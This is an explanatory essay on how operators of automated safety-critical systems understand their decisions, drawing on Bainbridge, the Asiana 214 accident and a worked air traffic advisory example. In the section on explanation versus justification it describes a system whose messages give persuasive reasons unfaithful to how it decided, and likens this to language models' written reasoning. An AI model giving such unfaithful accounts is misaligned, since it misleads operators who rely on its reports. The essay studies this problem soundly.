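# Explaining the decisions of automated safety-critical systems to human operators: what understandability means and how to test it

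## What do operators of automated systems have to understand?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage. *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*, from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), lists aviation, air traffic control, process plants, drilling and healthcare among its examples. Computers do much of the work in such systems, such as holding an aircraft's speed, keeping a chemical reactor within its limits, or proposing a new course to a ship's navigator. But a person, the operator, usually stays in charge. The operator supervises or uses the system while it runs, can accept, correct or override what it does, and is responsible for the result. The engineer who designed the system and the investigator who studies it after an accident are not operators in this sense.

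Operators can correct an automated system only when they understand it, but they often cannot follow how it reaches its decisions. Psychologists and engineers have worked on this problem since well before the current wave of artificial intelligence (AI), and the older work is still the best place to start.

### From controlling to supervising

Designers have often automated a process because they thought the human operator unreliable. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that the operator is still left with whatever the designer cannot work out how to automate, and now also has to check that the automatic system is working and take over when it is not. This new role is usually called supervisory control. Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work*, describe it as starting,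 monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically.

Bainbridge, a psychologist who wrote mainly about process plants, thought that both parts of this job, taking over and watching, were harder than they looked. Taking over needs skill, which fades without use. After a long spell of watching, an operator who once moved a plant smoothly from one setting to another may make it oscillate around the target. Taking over also needs a sense of what the plant is doing at the moment. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this sense, but a supervisor who has to act at once doesn't have that time. As for watching, vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

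Practice and alarms help with some of this, but not with another problem that Bainbridge raised. The owners installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more things at once, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether a decision looks acceptable. But if human judgement was too poor to make the decision, it is an odd standard to check it by, and Bainbridge called the monitor's task impossible. If operators must check the details, she wrote, then the computer has to decide by methods and criteria, and at a pace, that they can follow, even where this is not the most efficient way. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with the computer cannot go back through its sequence of decisions to see how much of it they agree with. Much of the later work on explanation can be read as an attempt to let operators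 trace decisions this way without making the computer less efficient.

Forty years later, Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, found that Bainbridge's warnings still held. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) also restates her "automation conundrum": the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. She cites a count of 26 accidents at major air carriers between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding what the automation was doing and working with it. That is a small number for four decades of airline flying, and it leaves out the accidents that automation prevented. But such accidents can happen even when the automation has not failed.

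### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck the seawall in front of the runway while landing at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. Cox (2014), an investigator on the case for the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), wrote in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that the automation "worked exactly as designed". The main equipment involved was the autothrottle, which sets engine thrust to hold a chosen speed.

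A trainee captain was flying, with an instructor beside him and a relief pilot watching from a third seat. The sky was clear, but the runway's electronic glideslope was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent largely by eye. Five nautical miles out, they were about 400 feet too high. The official history of the flight, reproduced in a case study by Albright (2020), records the next events to a fraction of a second. At 11:26:25 the trainee selected flight level change, a mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude the crew have set. He hoped to descend faster, but the set altitude was 3,000 feet, the height for an abandoned landing. The aircraft was already well below that, so the automation added thrust and began a climb. The trainee disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. When a pilot overrides the levers in this mode, the autothrottle stops controlling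 thrust and speed, and each pilot's display shows the word HOLD. The mode changed at 11:26:33, about seven seconds after the trainee's selection.

The engines idled for the next 70 seconds. The aircraft descended through 500 feet at 137 knots, the right speed, but kept slowing. Twenty-eight seconds later, the instructor pushed the levers forward, but the aircraft was already below 100 feet and could no longer climb away.

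The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) attributes the loss of speed control to the flying pilot's "faulty mental model of the airplane's automation logic". A mental model is a person's picture of how something works, and the phrase "faulty mental model" covers several different gaps in understanding.

One thing operators have to understand is the system's present state. Nothing was controlling the speed, and the crew did not know it. The change was displayed in green letters, but none of the three pilots noticed it.

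They also did not understand why the aircraft behaved as it did. When the climb began, the trainee immediately saw that he did not want it. But he had apparently forgotten setting 3,000 feet less than a minute earlier, according to an NTSB investigator's talk reported in *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015). A pilot who connects the climb with the altitude setting can change the setting. Without making that connection, the trainee could only counteract the climb, and doing so put the autothrottle into HOLD.

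The trainee was wrong in two ways about what the autothrottle would do next. He believed that it would resume controlling speed after his override, and he expected "wakeup", a protective feature, to switch it on if speed fell too low. With the flaps as they were, the threshold for wakeup was 124 knots, 8 knots below the reference landing speed of 132. The flight recorder shows the aircraft at 122 knots about twelve seconds before the levers moved, so wakeup would have activated by then if it had worked as he imagined, but it does not work in HOLD. There was another way to restore automatic speed control. With the autopilot off, turning off both pilots' flight directors (the displays that guide their steering) returns the autothrottle to its speed mode. The two switches were never off at the same time, and NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides for the board's meeting on the accident,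 notes that the 777's manuals did not mention this effect.

Robert Sumwalt, a member of the board, complained about the documentation ("Nowhere in the documentation is it clear"), as AOPA, a US pilots' association, reported. But two pilots from the trainee's class said that their instructor had specifically warned them that the autothrottle would not re-engage from HOLD, according to the news agency UPI (2013). The trainee nevertheless thought it was "always working". Cox found that the simulator session on wakeup did not include the exception. This roughly fits Bainbridge's prediction that people who get such knowledge in a classroom, without practical exercises, will not understand or remember much of it.

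The board gave four failures by the crew as the probable cause: they mismanaged the descent, unintentionally switched off speed control, monitored airspeed poorly and decided too late to abandon the landing. It listed the complexity of the automation, and its inadequate description in manuals and training, as contributing factors. The instruments showed the airspeed throughout, and a pilot who watched it would not have needed to understand HOLD to see that something was wrong, which is why Cox found the crew's inaction hard to understand. Rosenkrans reports a partial explanation from Cox's colleague William Bramble: the crew believed that the autothrottle was controlling speed, and people look less at what they think is under control. If he is right, the misunderstanding contributed to the accident by making the crew less likely to check the airspeed, which would have shown them their mistake.

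Knowing what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next corresponds fairly well to the usual definition of situation awareness, which is perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and foreseeing what comes next. Researchers have ways of measuring situation awareness.

### Who else wants an explanation

The NTSB adopted its report 353 days after the crash. Most of what it had to explain about the automation happened in the 77 seconds between when the trainee selected the mode and when the instructor pushed the levers. A pilot with half a minute may have no use for an explanation that serves an investigator with a year, or for the explanations that serve most other people who ask about automated decisions.

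| Who asks | Typical question | Time available | What the answer is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Is this decision right, here and now? | Seconds to minutes | Accepting, correcting or overriding it |
| Developer | What makes the system go wrong, and how often? | Weeks or months | Changing the design or the data |
| Accident investigator | What did the system and the crew do, and why? | Months | Findings and recommendations |
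| Member of the public | On what grounds did this decision go against me? | Days to years | Contesting it or accepting it |

Much of the writing on the subject concerns the lower rows of the table. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York gives four reasons for wanting explanations: to justify a decision to a regulator or assessor, to correct a model's errors in training, to improve its performance, and to discover what influences its learning. None of these is to help an operator decide within half a minute whether to go along with the system. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the examples of a job candidate who sues for discrimination and a bank customer who asks about a low credit limit. Theis and colleagues reviewed the literature with air traffic control as their intended application and found two main groups of users: developers, who need information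 about a model's internal operations, and end users, who need information about its results or behaviour. The European aviation regulator makes a similar distinction in its guidance.

A local explanation gives the reason the system produced a particular output for a particular input. A global explanation describes how the system works in general, for instance which kinds of information it uses. Developers need global explanations, while an operator in the middle of a decision mostly needs local ones. But Asiana 214 suggests that operators also need some global knowledge beforehand. The display showed that the autothrottle was in HOLD, a local fact that takes only seconds to absorb. It would have alarmed only a pilot who already knew that wakeup does not work in HOLD.

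### Written rules and learned models

Engineers wrote the rules that the 777's autothrottle follows, and its behaviour still surprised several experienced pilots, so hand-written rules don't guarantee that operators will understand a system. But the exception that surprised the crew can be stated in one sentence, and once someone has identified it, the airline can print it in a manual and have pilots practise it in a simulator.

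There may be no sentence that states the rule a learned model follows. A learned model is a program produced by training, a procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's outputs fit a set of examples, and nobody writes down the resulting rule. Endsley notes that even the developers often do not know which features of a situation the model uses, or how it uses them. Operators then have to build their mental models by watching what the system does in case after case. Research she cites found that people readily adopt highly inaccurate mental models this way, and that these are very hard to correct.

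Training creates two further difficulties. A model tends to do worse in situations unlike its training examples, which are the situations in which people expect the operator to step in, and the operator usually cannot tell when one has arisen. A model can also change as its makers train it on new data, leaving the operator's understanding of it out of date. A manufacturer can avoid this by freezing the model between releases, but operators then need retraining for every release. Endsley's first irony, that AI "is still not that intelligent", is now more dated than the rest of her paper. Her other four ironies do not depend on it, and she frames them as problems that get worse as the systems improve.

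Some learned models are simple enough for people to follow directly. Theis and colleagues give linear regression and decision trees as examples. For other models, above all large neural networks, researchers mostly use post hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains the decision after it is made. One such method works backwards through the network from an output and marks the parts of the input that contributed most to it. Another looks for changes to the input that would have led to a different output. Endsley argues that such methods have often been more useful to developers than to end users, and that people who must decide in real time cannot work through complex explanations.

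### A controller and an advisory

A hypothetical example shows how these demands apply to a single decision. An air traffic controller manages a block of high-altitude airspace where any two aircraft must stay at least either 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. An advisory system predicts the paths of all the aircraft, looks for pairs that would break this rule, and proposes how to keep them apart. A message on the controller's screen advises turning aircraft A left by 20 degrees because of aircraft B, which is at the same level on a crossing track. The controller can relay the instruction to A's pilot, change it, or do something else.

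The controller has little time to think. At 480 knots, a normal cruising speed for a jet, an aircraft covers 8 nautical miles a minute. A 20-degree turn moves it sideways by about a third of the distance it flies (the sine of 20 degrees is 0.34), so A must fly about 15 miles, which takes a little under two minutes, to get 5 miles from its old track. The separation between A and B also depends on B's movement, so this is only a rough guide. If the controller spends a minute studying the system's reasons, A flies 8 miles in that time.

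These are some of the things that the controller may want to know:

- Where are A and B now, and where and when would they come too close?
- Does the forecast include the descent for which the controller cleared B a moment ago?
- Why turn A and not B?
- Why left, and why 20 degrees when 10 would cost A less fuel?
- Why a turn at all, when a climb of 1,000 feet would also satisfy the rule?
- Does the turn bring A closer to some third aircraft?
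- How long can the decision wait?
- Will the system propose a turn back to the original route, or does the controller have to remember it?
- How well does the system cope with traffic and weather like today's?

The explanation "because of aircraft B" leaves almost all of these questions unanswered. When traffic is light, the controller may not ask them, because the turn looks sensible and there is room for it. Skipping the question about B's descent is particularly dangerous, because if the forecast leaves out the descent, the advisory can be wrong even though the system calculated correctly.

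## What makes a decision understandable?

The message "because of aircraft B" gives the controller a reason for the turn, and a designer could easily add more. How much more the controller needs before the decision counts as understandable depends on the definition, and researchers disagree about that. *A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI as Incomprehensible, Interpretable, or Understandable* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2021) reviews definitions of transparency, interpretability, explainability and understandability. For each term, it finds at least one published definition that means how well people can understand the system. Other writers distinguish between the terms. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) reports a usage in computer science in which a system is interpretable if someone can show formally that its outputs are optimal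 or correct, even if no user could follow how it reaches them. Whether an advisory passes a test of understandability can therefore depend on the definition used.

### Knowing the cause

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of philosophical and psychological research on explanation, treats interpretability and explainability as the same thing. It defines them as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision", a definition taken from the computer scientists Biran and Cotton. Explaining a decision is one way to give an observer that understanding. Another is to build the system so that its decisions are easier to understand.

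The advised turn has many causes, including the separation rule, the radar data, the forecast and whatever weight the designers gave to fuel. No controller wants to hear them all. The research Miller reviews suggests that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they don't mention the alternative, and that a good answer picks out a difference between the two. In his example, Elizabeth opens a door because she is hot. That explains why she didn't leave the door shut, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason for that too. Similarly, "Because of aircraft B" explains why aircraft A should do something, but not why it should make the advised turn rather than a right turn, a smaller turn or a climb.

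As an invented example, suppose both aircraft fly at 480 knots and B is crossing from A's left at a right angle. A is 24 nautical miles from the point where the tracks cross, and B is 22.5. Seen from A, B moves along a straight line, and the closest the two will come is the distance from A to that line. If B's position relative to A is (x, y) and its relative velocity is (u, v), this distance is |xv − yu| / √(u² + v²).

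| What A does | Closest distance to B (nautical miles) |
|---|---|
| Flies straight on | 1.1 |
| Turns left 10 degrees now | 3.9 |
| Turns left 15 degrees now | 5.3 |
| Turns left 20 degrees now | 6.8 |
| Turns right 20 degrees now | 4.7 |
| Turns left 20 degrees in one minute | 4.8 |

A controller who wonders why 10 degrees would not do needs only the second row, because 3.9 miles is less than the required 5. One who would have turned A right needs the fifth. (Nothing in the table explains why the system did not advise a climb. Perhaps there is traffic above.)

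Defining understandability as understanding the cause has two weaknesses. First, the definition contains the word "understand", so it leaves open what the controller has to do with the cause. Miller himself warns that extracting a chain of causes and displaying it to people does not yet explain anything to them, as they may be unable to interpret it. Second, a controller can know exactly why the system advised the turn without knowing whether the advice is justified. If the system wrongly assumed that B would stay level, that assumption is part of the cause, but the controller still has to notice that it is false.

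### Predicting the decision, or expecting it

One could instead call a system understandable if people can predict what it will do. Mueller and colleagues write that a successful explanation should let users do this, including when the system is wrong. A major advantage of this definition is that researchers can count how often people predict correctly.

People can predict a system's decisions without understanding them well. After a month of watching, a controller may know that the system nearly always turns an aircraft behind crossing traffic, and may predict the direction correctly every day without knowing the reason. This knowledge stops helping when a new kind of case comes up. It is more useful to know that the system will advise the turn even when the crossing aircraft is about to descend, because the system does not receive clearances given by voice.

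People can also understand a decision they failed to predict. A controller who wrongly guessed 15 degrees can see from the table that 15 degrees leaves only 0.3 miles to spare and that the system allowed more room. *Explicability?* (2018), a survey of research on how observers interpret the behaviour of automated agents, similarly points out that an explanatory action can make sense of the whole behaviour even if an observer could not have predicted it. Requiring perfect prediction would also be odd because, as Bainbridge points out, the computer is there to take more into account than a person can.

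Researchers in automated planning, which concerns programs that work out sequences of actions, have a measure based on expectation. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, call a plan explicable to the degree that it is close to the plan the observer expects. They fitted a statistical model that related these distances to labels given by human observers, and used it to guide a search towards plans that people would find less puzzling. In the more formal version in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), the observer has a set of expected plans, and a plan's score falls as its distance from the nearest of them grows:

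E(π) = f(min D(π, π′)), where π′ ranges over the expected plans and f is a decreasing function.

The result depends heavily on D, the measure of distance, and *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI* (2021) notes that there is no consensus on it. The paper describes the difference in cost as one reasonable choice. Turning A left by 20 degrees uses about as much fuel as turning it right by 20, so by this measure a controller who expected a right turn should find the left turn perfectly explicable. But most controllers would want to know why the system chose left.

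A bigger difficulty is that the expectation may be wrong. Kulkarni and colleagues say that behaviour can seem inexplicable because the observer understands the system's planning model only partly or inaccurately. If the controller expects 10 degrees, the advisory loses marks for the controller's misjudgement. If the controller and the system have both overlooked B's descent, the turn matches the controller's expectation and gets full marks. *Explicability?* also suggests that the need for explicable behaviour may fade as people get used to an agent's "quirks", but they can do so without ever learning the reasons for them. So the score seems to measure surprise, and an operator can be mistaken without being surprised. Surprise is still worth measuring, since a decision that surprises nobody needs little explaining, and planning to reduce surprise is one way to build the kind of computer Bainbridge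 wanted, which decides by methods its operators can follow.

### Being able to use an account

In *True Enough* (2017), the philosopher Catherine Elgin treats understanding as a kind of grasp. A person who grasps a topic knows how to use what they know about it. In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) applies her work to safety engineering and says that people must be able to use an account to reason, explain and act, not merely recite it. He writes about the developers, assessors and decision makers who determine whether a system may go into service, and he calls the work preliminary. He does not discuss controllers who have only half a minute, but the idea fits them well.

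A controller can repeat the advice "left 20 degrees to pass behind B" without understanding the situation. Suppose A's pilot replies that there is a storm to the left. A controller who understands the situation can work out that turning right 20 degrees will not be enough, and that A needs a sharper right turn (30 degrees gives about 7.5 miles of separation) or a different level. That controller would also realise that after a minute's delay, the original 20-degree left turn would no longer keep the aircraft 5 miles apart.

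Elgin also says that, to support this, the parts of an account must fit together and back each other up, and examples must connect it to the world. A tailor's swatch is such an example, because it shows a customer a colour by having that colour. In engineering, test results, incidents and simulator runs can serve as examples. Bloomfield reports her view that a coherent account with no such connection is a delusion, and that examples give no understanding without an account to organise them. The trainee captain of Asiana 214 was close to the first case, because his beliefs about the autothrottle fitted together but his simulator training had never shown him where they failed. The controller who can predict the system after a month of watching, but has no idea why it acts as it does, is closer to the second.

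This definition suits operators better than the earlier ones. It includes both knowing causes and making predictions, as things that a person with a good understanding can use. But it does not specify which uses count or how well the person must manage them, and the answer will differ from one operator to another.

### Understandable to whom?

Mueller and colleagues argue that, strictly speaking, no text or diagram is an explanation in itself. Whether it explains anything depends on the material itself, what the person already knows and believes, the situation and its immediate demands, and what the person is trying to do. Material that doesn't help a particular person was only a candidate explanation for them. A plain description can turn out to be an explanation even if nobody intended it as one.

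An experienced controller may need only the message "A will pass 6.8 miles behind B", but a trainee may not know whether 6.8 miles is plenty or barely enough. Even the experienced controller may miss the point of the message while looking after fifteen other aircraft. *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) reviews research on such differences. The same information can produce less understanding under time pressure, and high workload and stress also change what people get from it. Technical detail can help an expert and hinder a novice. Yet novices learning a system may want detail, while experts in the middle of a task may reject a system that gives them unnecessary information. These findings about detail conflict unless one also considers what the person is doing.

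Kushwaha, Srinivasa Ragavan and Roy (2025), in *A Measure Based Generalizable Approach to Understandability*, want measures that a program can compute from the text, code or screen itself, rather than from the person using it. They propose six dimensions: perceptual quality, memory cost, how hard the patterns are to decode, cohesion, logical consistency, and how well concepts fit with related ones. One existing measure of this type counts the independent paths through a piece of software, on the principle that more paths mean more to keep in mind. Such measures could help weed out bad messages without an experiment. For example, an advisory that names nine aircraft and contains three nested conditions will be hard for any controller to understand.

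The reader still matters to understandability. For Kushwaha and colleagues, memory load depends partly on how familiar the elements are to the reader. They also say that their dimensions still need validating in user studies. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a linear model with hundreds of factors, which is formally simple but which hardly anyone can follow.

Verhagen and colleagues combine the two points of view. In their scheme, the system discloses information and clarifies it, while interpretability and understandability describe what the user knows as a result. Their example is a rescue robot working with a person in a collapsed house.

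- With an *incomprehensible* system, the robot heads for the kitchen and discloses nothing, so the person has nothing to go on.
- With an *interpretable* system, the robot announces that they should search the kitchen. The person can guess at a reason, and may guess wrong.
- With an *understandable* system, the robot adds that its sensors show two people trapped there, so the person knows how the decision depends on what the robot detected.

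Under this scheme, "turn A left 20 degrees" is interpretable, since the controller can guess that B is the problem, though the reason might be weather. The same message with the forecast and the rule attached is understandable. The division is useful because it separates showing a decision from showing the basis for it. But Verhagen and colleagues say that understandability depends on the user's background knowledge. If so, the same system can be understandable to one controller and only interpretable to another, so sorting systems into the three categories is a little misleading. They also propose that clarifying gives users more knowledge than disclosing, but leave this for future experiments to test.

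### Leaving things out

The distances in the table above are not strictly accurate, because they leave out the time A takes to turn, the effect of the wind and any change in either aircraft's altitude. A complete account would include all of these, along with the uncertainty in every forecast and a list of every manoeuvre that the system considered and rejected, but a controller would not have time to read it before the aircraft met.

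Elgin uses the term "felicitous falsehoods" for simplifications that are not literally true but are true enough for the purpose, and that help because of what they leave out. Bloomfield stresses that this is a stronger claim than admitting that models have limitations, because any useful account has to select what to include, which makes departures from truth a permanent and valuable part of understanding. Mueller and colleagues make a similarly strong claim, that a user may prefer a simple and perhaps even misleading explanation if it helps them avoid error.

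A simplification that is accurate enough for one purpose can be dangerous for another. Suppose the controller has just cleared B to descend, but the forecast assumes that B will stay level. If the system advises turning A left, the mistake probably only adds a few unnecessary miles to A's flight, because B soon descends out of the way. If the system advises A to descend by 1,000 feet, the same mistake would send A down alongside B and could kill people. "The autothrottle wakes up if the speed gets too low" was also true enough for almost every flight, but it was false in HOLD.

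This suggests that an explanation can safely leave out a detail if knowing it would not change what the operator should do. If the detail would change that in some rare case, the operator has to know the exception in advance, or the system has to flag the case when it comes up. If every message includes every detail, the operator may overlook the one that matters.

The rule is hard to apply because the designer must already know the exceptions, and with a learned model, perhaps nobody does. Experience does not always reveal them either. Bloomfield, drawing on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, warns that when something unprecedented happens, people's first impulse is to force it into their old categories. Mueller and colleagues note that users may try to preserve their simplified picture when they meet information that challenges it.

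### The feeling of understanding

Asking controllers whether they understand the advisories is an unreliable test because of a bias that the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil described in 2002, the illusion of explanatory depth. People believe they understand a complex system in detail, but, as Bloomfield summarises it, their understanding is shown to be shallow when someone challenges them to explain the system step by step. A controller who has used the system every day for a year may feel sure of how it picks a heading, until a colleague asks how it accounts for wind, or for a clearance given by voice ten seconds ago.

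Feeling that you understand a decision is weak evidence that you do, because other things can produce the same feeling. Bloomfield lists familiarity, coherence and fluent output from a tool as things that reviewers may mistake for understanding. A well-written message about a wrong forecast has all three. Some people are also content with explanations that mention few causes, and Mueller and colleagues connect this personality trait with the illusion of understanding. Two controllers with the same knowledge could therefore rate their understanding quite differently.

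A feeling of *not* understanding may deserve more attention. Bloomfield wants reviewers to examine any unease they have about a safety argument, because it may be a sign that something does not fit. A controller's sense that an advisory is odd could well be the same kind of sign, even if the controller cannot say why. Many skilled people reliably do things that they explain badly, so a controller who cannot give a step-by-step explanation may still have a practical grasp, and it is safer to judge by what the controller can do.

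### A working definition

A type of decision is understandable to a given group of operators if they can predict how the decision would change with the situation, tell whether it is sound, and correct it if it is not. They must be able to do this with their normal information and workload, in the time available, and at a stated rate of success. A decision is sound if it would be safe given all the facts of the situation, including those the system never received.

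Every part needs filling in before anyone can test it. For the turn advisory, the result might look like this, with rates of success invented for illustration:

| Part of the definition | Turn advisory |
|---|---|
| Which operators | Controllers qualified for this airspace, with normal busy-hour traffic |
| Which decisions | Advised turns for two aircraft on crossing tracks, including cases where the forecast lacks a recent clearance |
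| What they must be able to do | Say what the system would advise if a stated fact were different; accept sound advice; reject unsound advice and give a safe instruction instead |
| How fast | Within 30 seconds of the message |
| How often they must be right | 90% of predictions, 95% of sound advisories, 99% of unsound ones |

The time limit comes from the geometry. If A starts turning more than about 50 seconds late, a 20-degree turn will no longer keep the aircraft 5 miles apart. The pilot's reply and the turn itself might take up 20 of those seconds.

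The list includes prediction because a controller could otherwise pass by ignoring the system and working out every conflict alone, which would not show whether the system's decisions are understandable. The definition does not directly require knowing the cause of a decision, so an operator who could do everything in the table without knowing the cause would still count as understanding the decision. Someone who thinks understanding means knowing the cause may object to this. The standard would be too low for an accident investigator, but it seems enough for a controller, provided that the test cases are new so that nobody can pass from memory.

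The rate of correct judgments needs to be measured separately for sound and unsound advisories. If one advisory in 200 is unsound, a controller who accepts everything is right 99.5% of the time and may have understood nothing. Even the 99% in the table is less strict than it looks. At that rate, a controller would accept one unsound advisory in 100, or one in every 20,000 advisories overall. A controller who handles 50 advisories a shift would follow an unsound one about once in 400 shifts, and a service with 1,000 such controllers working each day would see this two or three times a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on how bad the unsound advisories are and on what else would catch them.

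## How does an explanation differ from a justification?

A controller who wants to tell sound advice from unsound will look at the reasons given for it. These may form an explanation, which describes how the system actually reached its decision, or a justification, which shows why the decision is a good one, regardless of how the system reached it. Miller makes the same distinction, again following Biran and Cotton. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the process that produced the decision, but a justification can be sound without being faithful.

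Writers do not use "explanation" and "justification" consistently. Miller finds that authors use related terms interchangeably, sometimes within a single article, and Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, report that AI researchers have still not agreed on definitions. Mueller and colleagues cite an example from the computer scientist Ed Felten: people may understand how an algorithm works and still want an "explanation" of how it fits a legal or moral code. Miller would call this a justification. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, follow a legal usage in which an explanation is part of a justification. The explanation identifies the main factors behind a decision, and the rest of the justification shows why the decision was right and just.

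Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, uses the terms in nearly the opposite way. He says a system justifies its behaviour by following society's norms and explaining what it did in terms of them. In his example, a driver speeds and runs red lights to get a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital, then defends this by saying that a life was in danger. Langley requires the stated reason to be the driver's real one. Because usage varies this much, a contract that requires "explanations" from an advisory system could be read either way.

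### Four messages about one turn

In the same crossing as before, B comes from A's left. If both aircraft fly straight on, they will pass 1.1 nautical miles apart in just under three minutes. The advised 20-degree left turn takes A 6.8 miles behind B.

Now suppose B's pilot has just asked to avoid a storm, and the controller has approved a 25-degree right turn by voice, so the clearance never reaches the system. With B turning, A should stay on its heading, and B will pass 6.1 miles behind it. If A also makes the advised turn, the two aircraft will turn towards each other and come within 0.4 miles.

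The example also has two versions of the system. The first forecasts the paths and advises the smallest turn, in steps of 5 degrees, that keeps the aircraft at least 6 miles apart. Its message shows the forecast, including B's heading, and the 6-mile rule. The second is a model trained on past controllers' decisions. It advises a left turn because controllers in this area usually turned traffic left to avoid a military zone on the right. A separate program then calculates the geometry from the same forecast and generates the message, "Turning left takes A safely behind B with little delay."

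| Case | What B does | What made the system pick left 20 | Reasons in the message | Closest distance if A turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful explanation of a good decision | Holds its heading | Forecast and 6-mile rule | The same forecast and rule | 6.8 miles |
| Faithful explanation of a bad decision | Turns right | Forecast and 6-mile rule | The same forecast and rule | 0.4 miles |
| Sound justification that the system never used | Holds its heading | Past controllers' habit | Safely behind B, little delay | 6.8 miles |
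| Persuasive justification of a bad decision | Turns right | Past controllers' habit | Safely behind B, little delay | 0.4 miles |

In the first case, the controller should accept the turn. She can see on her screen that B's heading matches the message, and she knows of nothing that will change it.

In the second case, she should refuse the recommendation and leave A alone. The explanation is useful because it accurately shows the system's mistaken reasoning, including the assumption that B will hold its heading. She knows this assumption is false because she approved B's turn herself.

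She should accept the turn in the third case too, because it is safe and the geometric argument for it is correct. But she would be wrong to conclude that the system chooses turns by working out the geometry. If B came from the right instead, at the same distances, the model might still turn A left as usual, and this would leave only 4.7 miles. The separate program could catch this, but only if its designers let it withhold approval instead of making it justify every choice the model makes.

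In the last case she should refuse, but the message is identical to the one in the third, and nothing in it reminds her of B's heading. She will catch the mistake only if she remembers her own clearance or notices on the radar that B has begun to turn. Otherwise she may well accept, an error that researchers call overreliance and have measured in experiments.

So the operator can sometimes judge whether a decision is good by comparing the message with what she knows, but she can't tell whether the message is faithful just by reading it, since the second version's writers could easily have copied the first version's format. The same doubt applies to the reasoning that language models write out. She depends on the manufacturer to find out beforehand how the messages relate to the decisions, and to tell her.

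She caught the error in the second case because the assumption was visible, and a justification can also include assumptions. If the second version's message had read "If B holds its heading, A will pass 6.8 miles behind it", she could have caught the error just as easily, even though the system did not choose the turn on that basis. For judging a single turn, whether the reasons are complete enough to check may matter more than whether they are faithful.

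### Programs that recited their rules

Researchers met this problem in the 1970s and 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. Mueller and colleagues describe the first explainable systems as attempts to put a program's internal goals and strategies into words. The best known was MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others built at Stanford University to suggest what bacteria were causing an infection and which antibiotics to give. When MYCIN asked for a fact about the patient, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply. Typing HOW showed the rules behind a conclusion. Because MYCIN reached its conclusions by applying these rules, its explanations were about as faithful as an explanation can be.

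They still left obvious questions unanswered. William Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, and in 1983 he published an analysis of what the rules lacked. One rule advised against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to calcium in growing teeth and can stain them permanently, but the program did not include this fact. MYCIN could give the right advice without it, but a doctor needs it to judge when to break the rule, because stained teeth may be acceptable if the drug cures a dangerous infection. Another rule checked that the patient was over 17 before it asked about alcoholism. The age limit was there to avoid asking whether a small child was an alcoholic, but a student could easily mistake it for a medical fact.

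William Swartout, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found the same gap in a program that advised doctors on doses of the heart drug digitalis. Translating the program's steps into English showed what it did, but usually not why this was reasonable medicine. His solution, also published in 1983, was XPLAIN. Swartout gave XPLAIN medical facts (for example, that high calcium makes dangerous heart rhythms more likely) and principles (for example, that the program should lower the dose when a patient has a condition that makes the drug more dangerous). XPLAIN built the advisory program from these, so Swartout didn't have to write it by hand, and recorded how each step followed from them. When a doctor asked why the program needed the calcium level, the answer could come from that record.

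XPLAIN's answers were justifications because they showed why a step was good medicine, but they were also indirectly faithful. The finished program didn't reason about heart rhythms when it calculated a dose, but it contained the step because of that reasoning. The turn advisory could benefit from something similar. If a controller asks why a 15-degree turn isn't enough, when it leaves 5.3 miles and the law requires 5, she learns from the first version's message only that the system requires 6. To learn why it requires 6, she would need the designers' rationale, which might be that forecasts of this length are often wrong by half a mile or more.

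A learned model has no such record, because nobody derives its steps from principles. Its designers can say why they chose the data and the training method, but the controller learns little from that about a particular left turn.

### Kinds of reasons

Philosophers draw a related distinction between normative and motivating reasons, which helps with the third and fourth cases. A normative reason counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone acts on it. A motivating reason is the consideration on which a person acted. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, give the example of John, who suspects that he has a blood-borne disease. His motivating reason for donating blood is that the blood service will test it and tell him the result. But his doctor could test him without putting anyone else at risk, so on balance the normative reasons are against donating.

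Babic and colleagues treat "explanatory" as another word for "motivating". Other philosophers, such as Maria Alvarez in *Kinds of Reasons* (2010), separate the two, because facts a person never considered can also explain what they did. If a tired controller misreads B's level and turns A unnecessarily, her motivating reason is the conflict she thinks she sees. Her tiredness is an explanatory reason, but she would be unlikely to give it as her reason for the turn.

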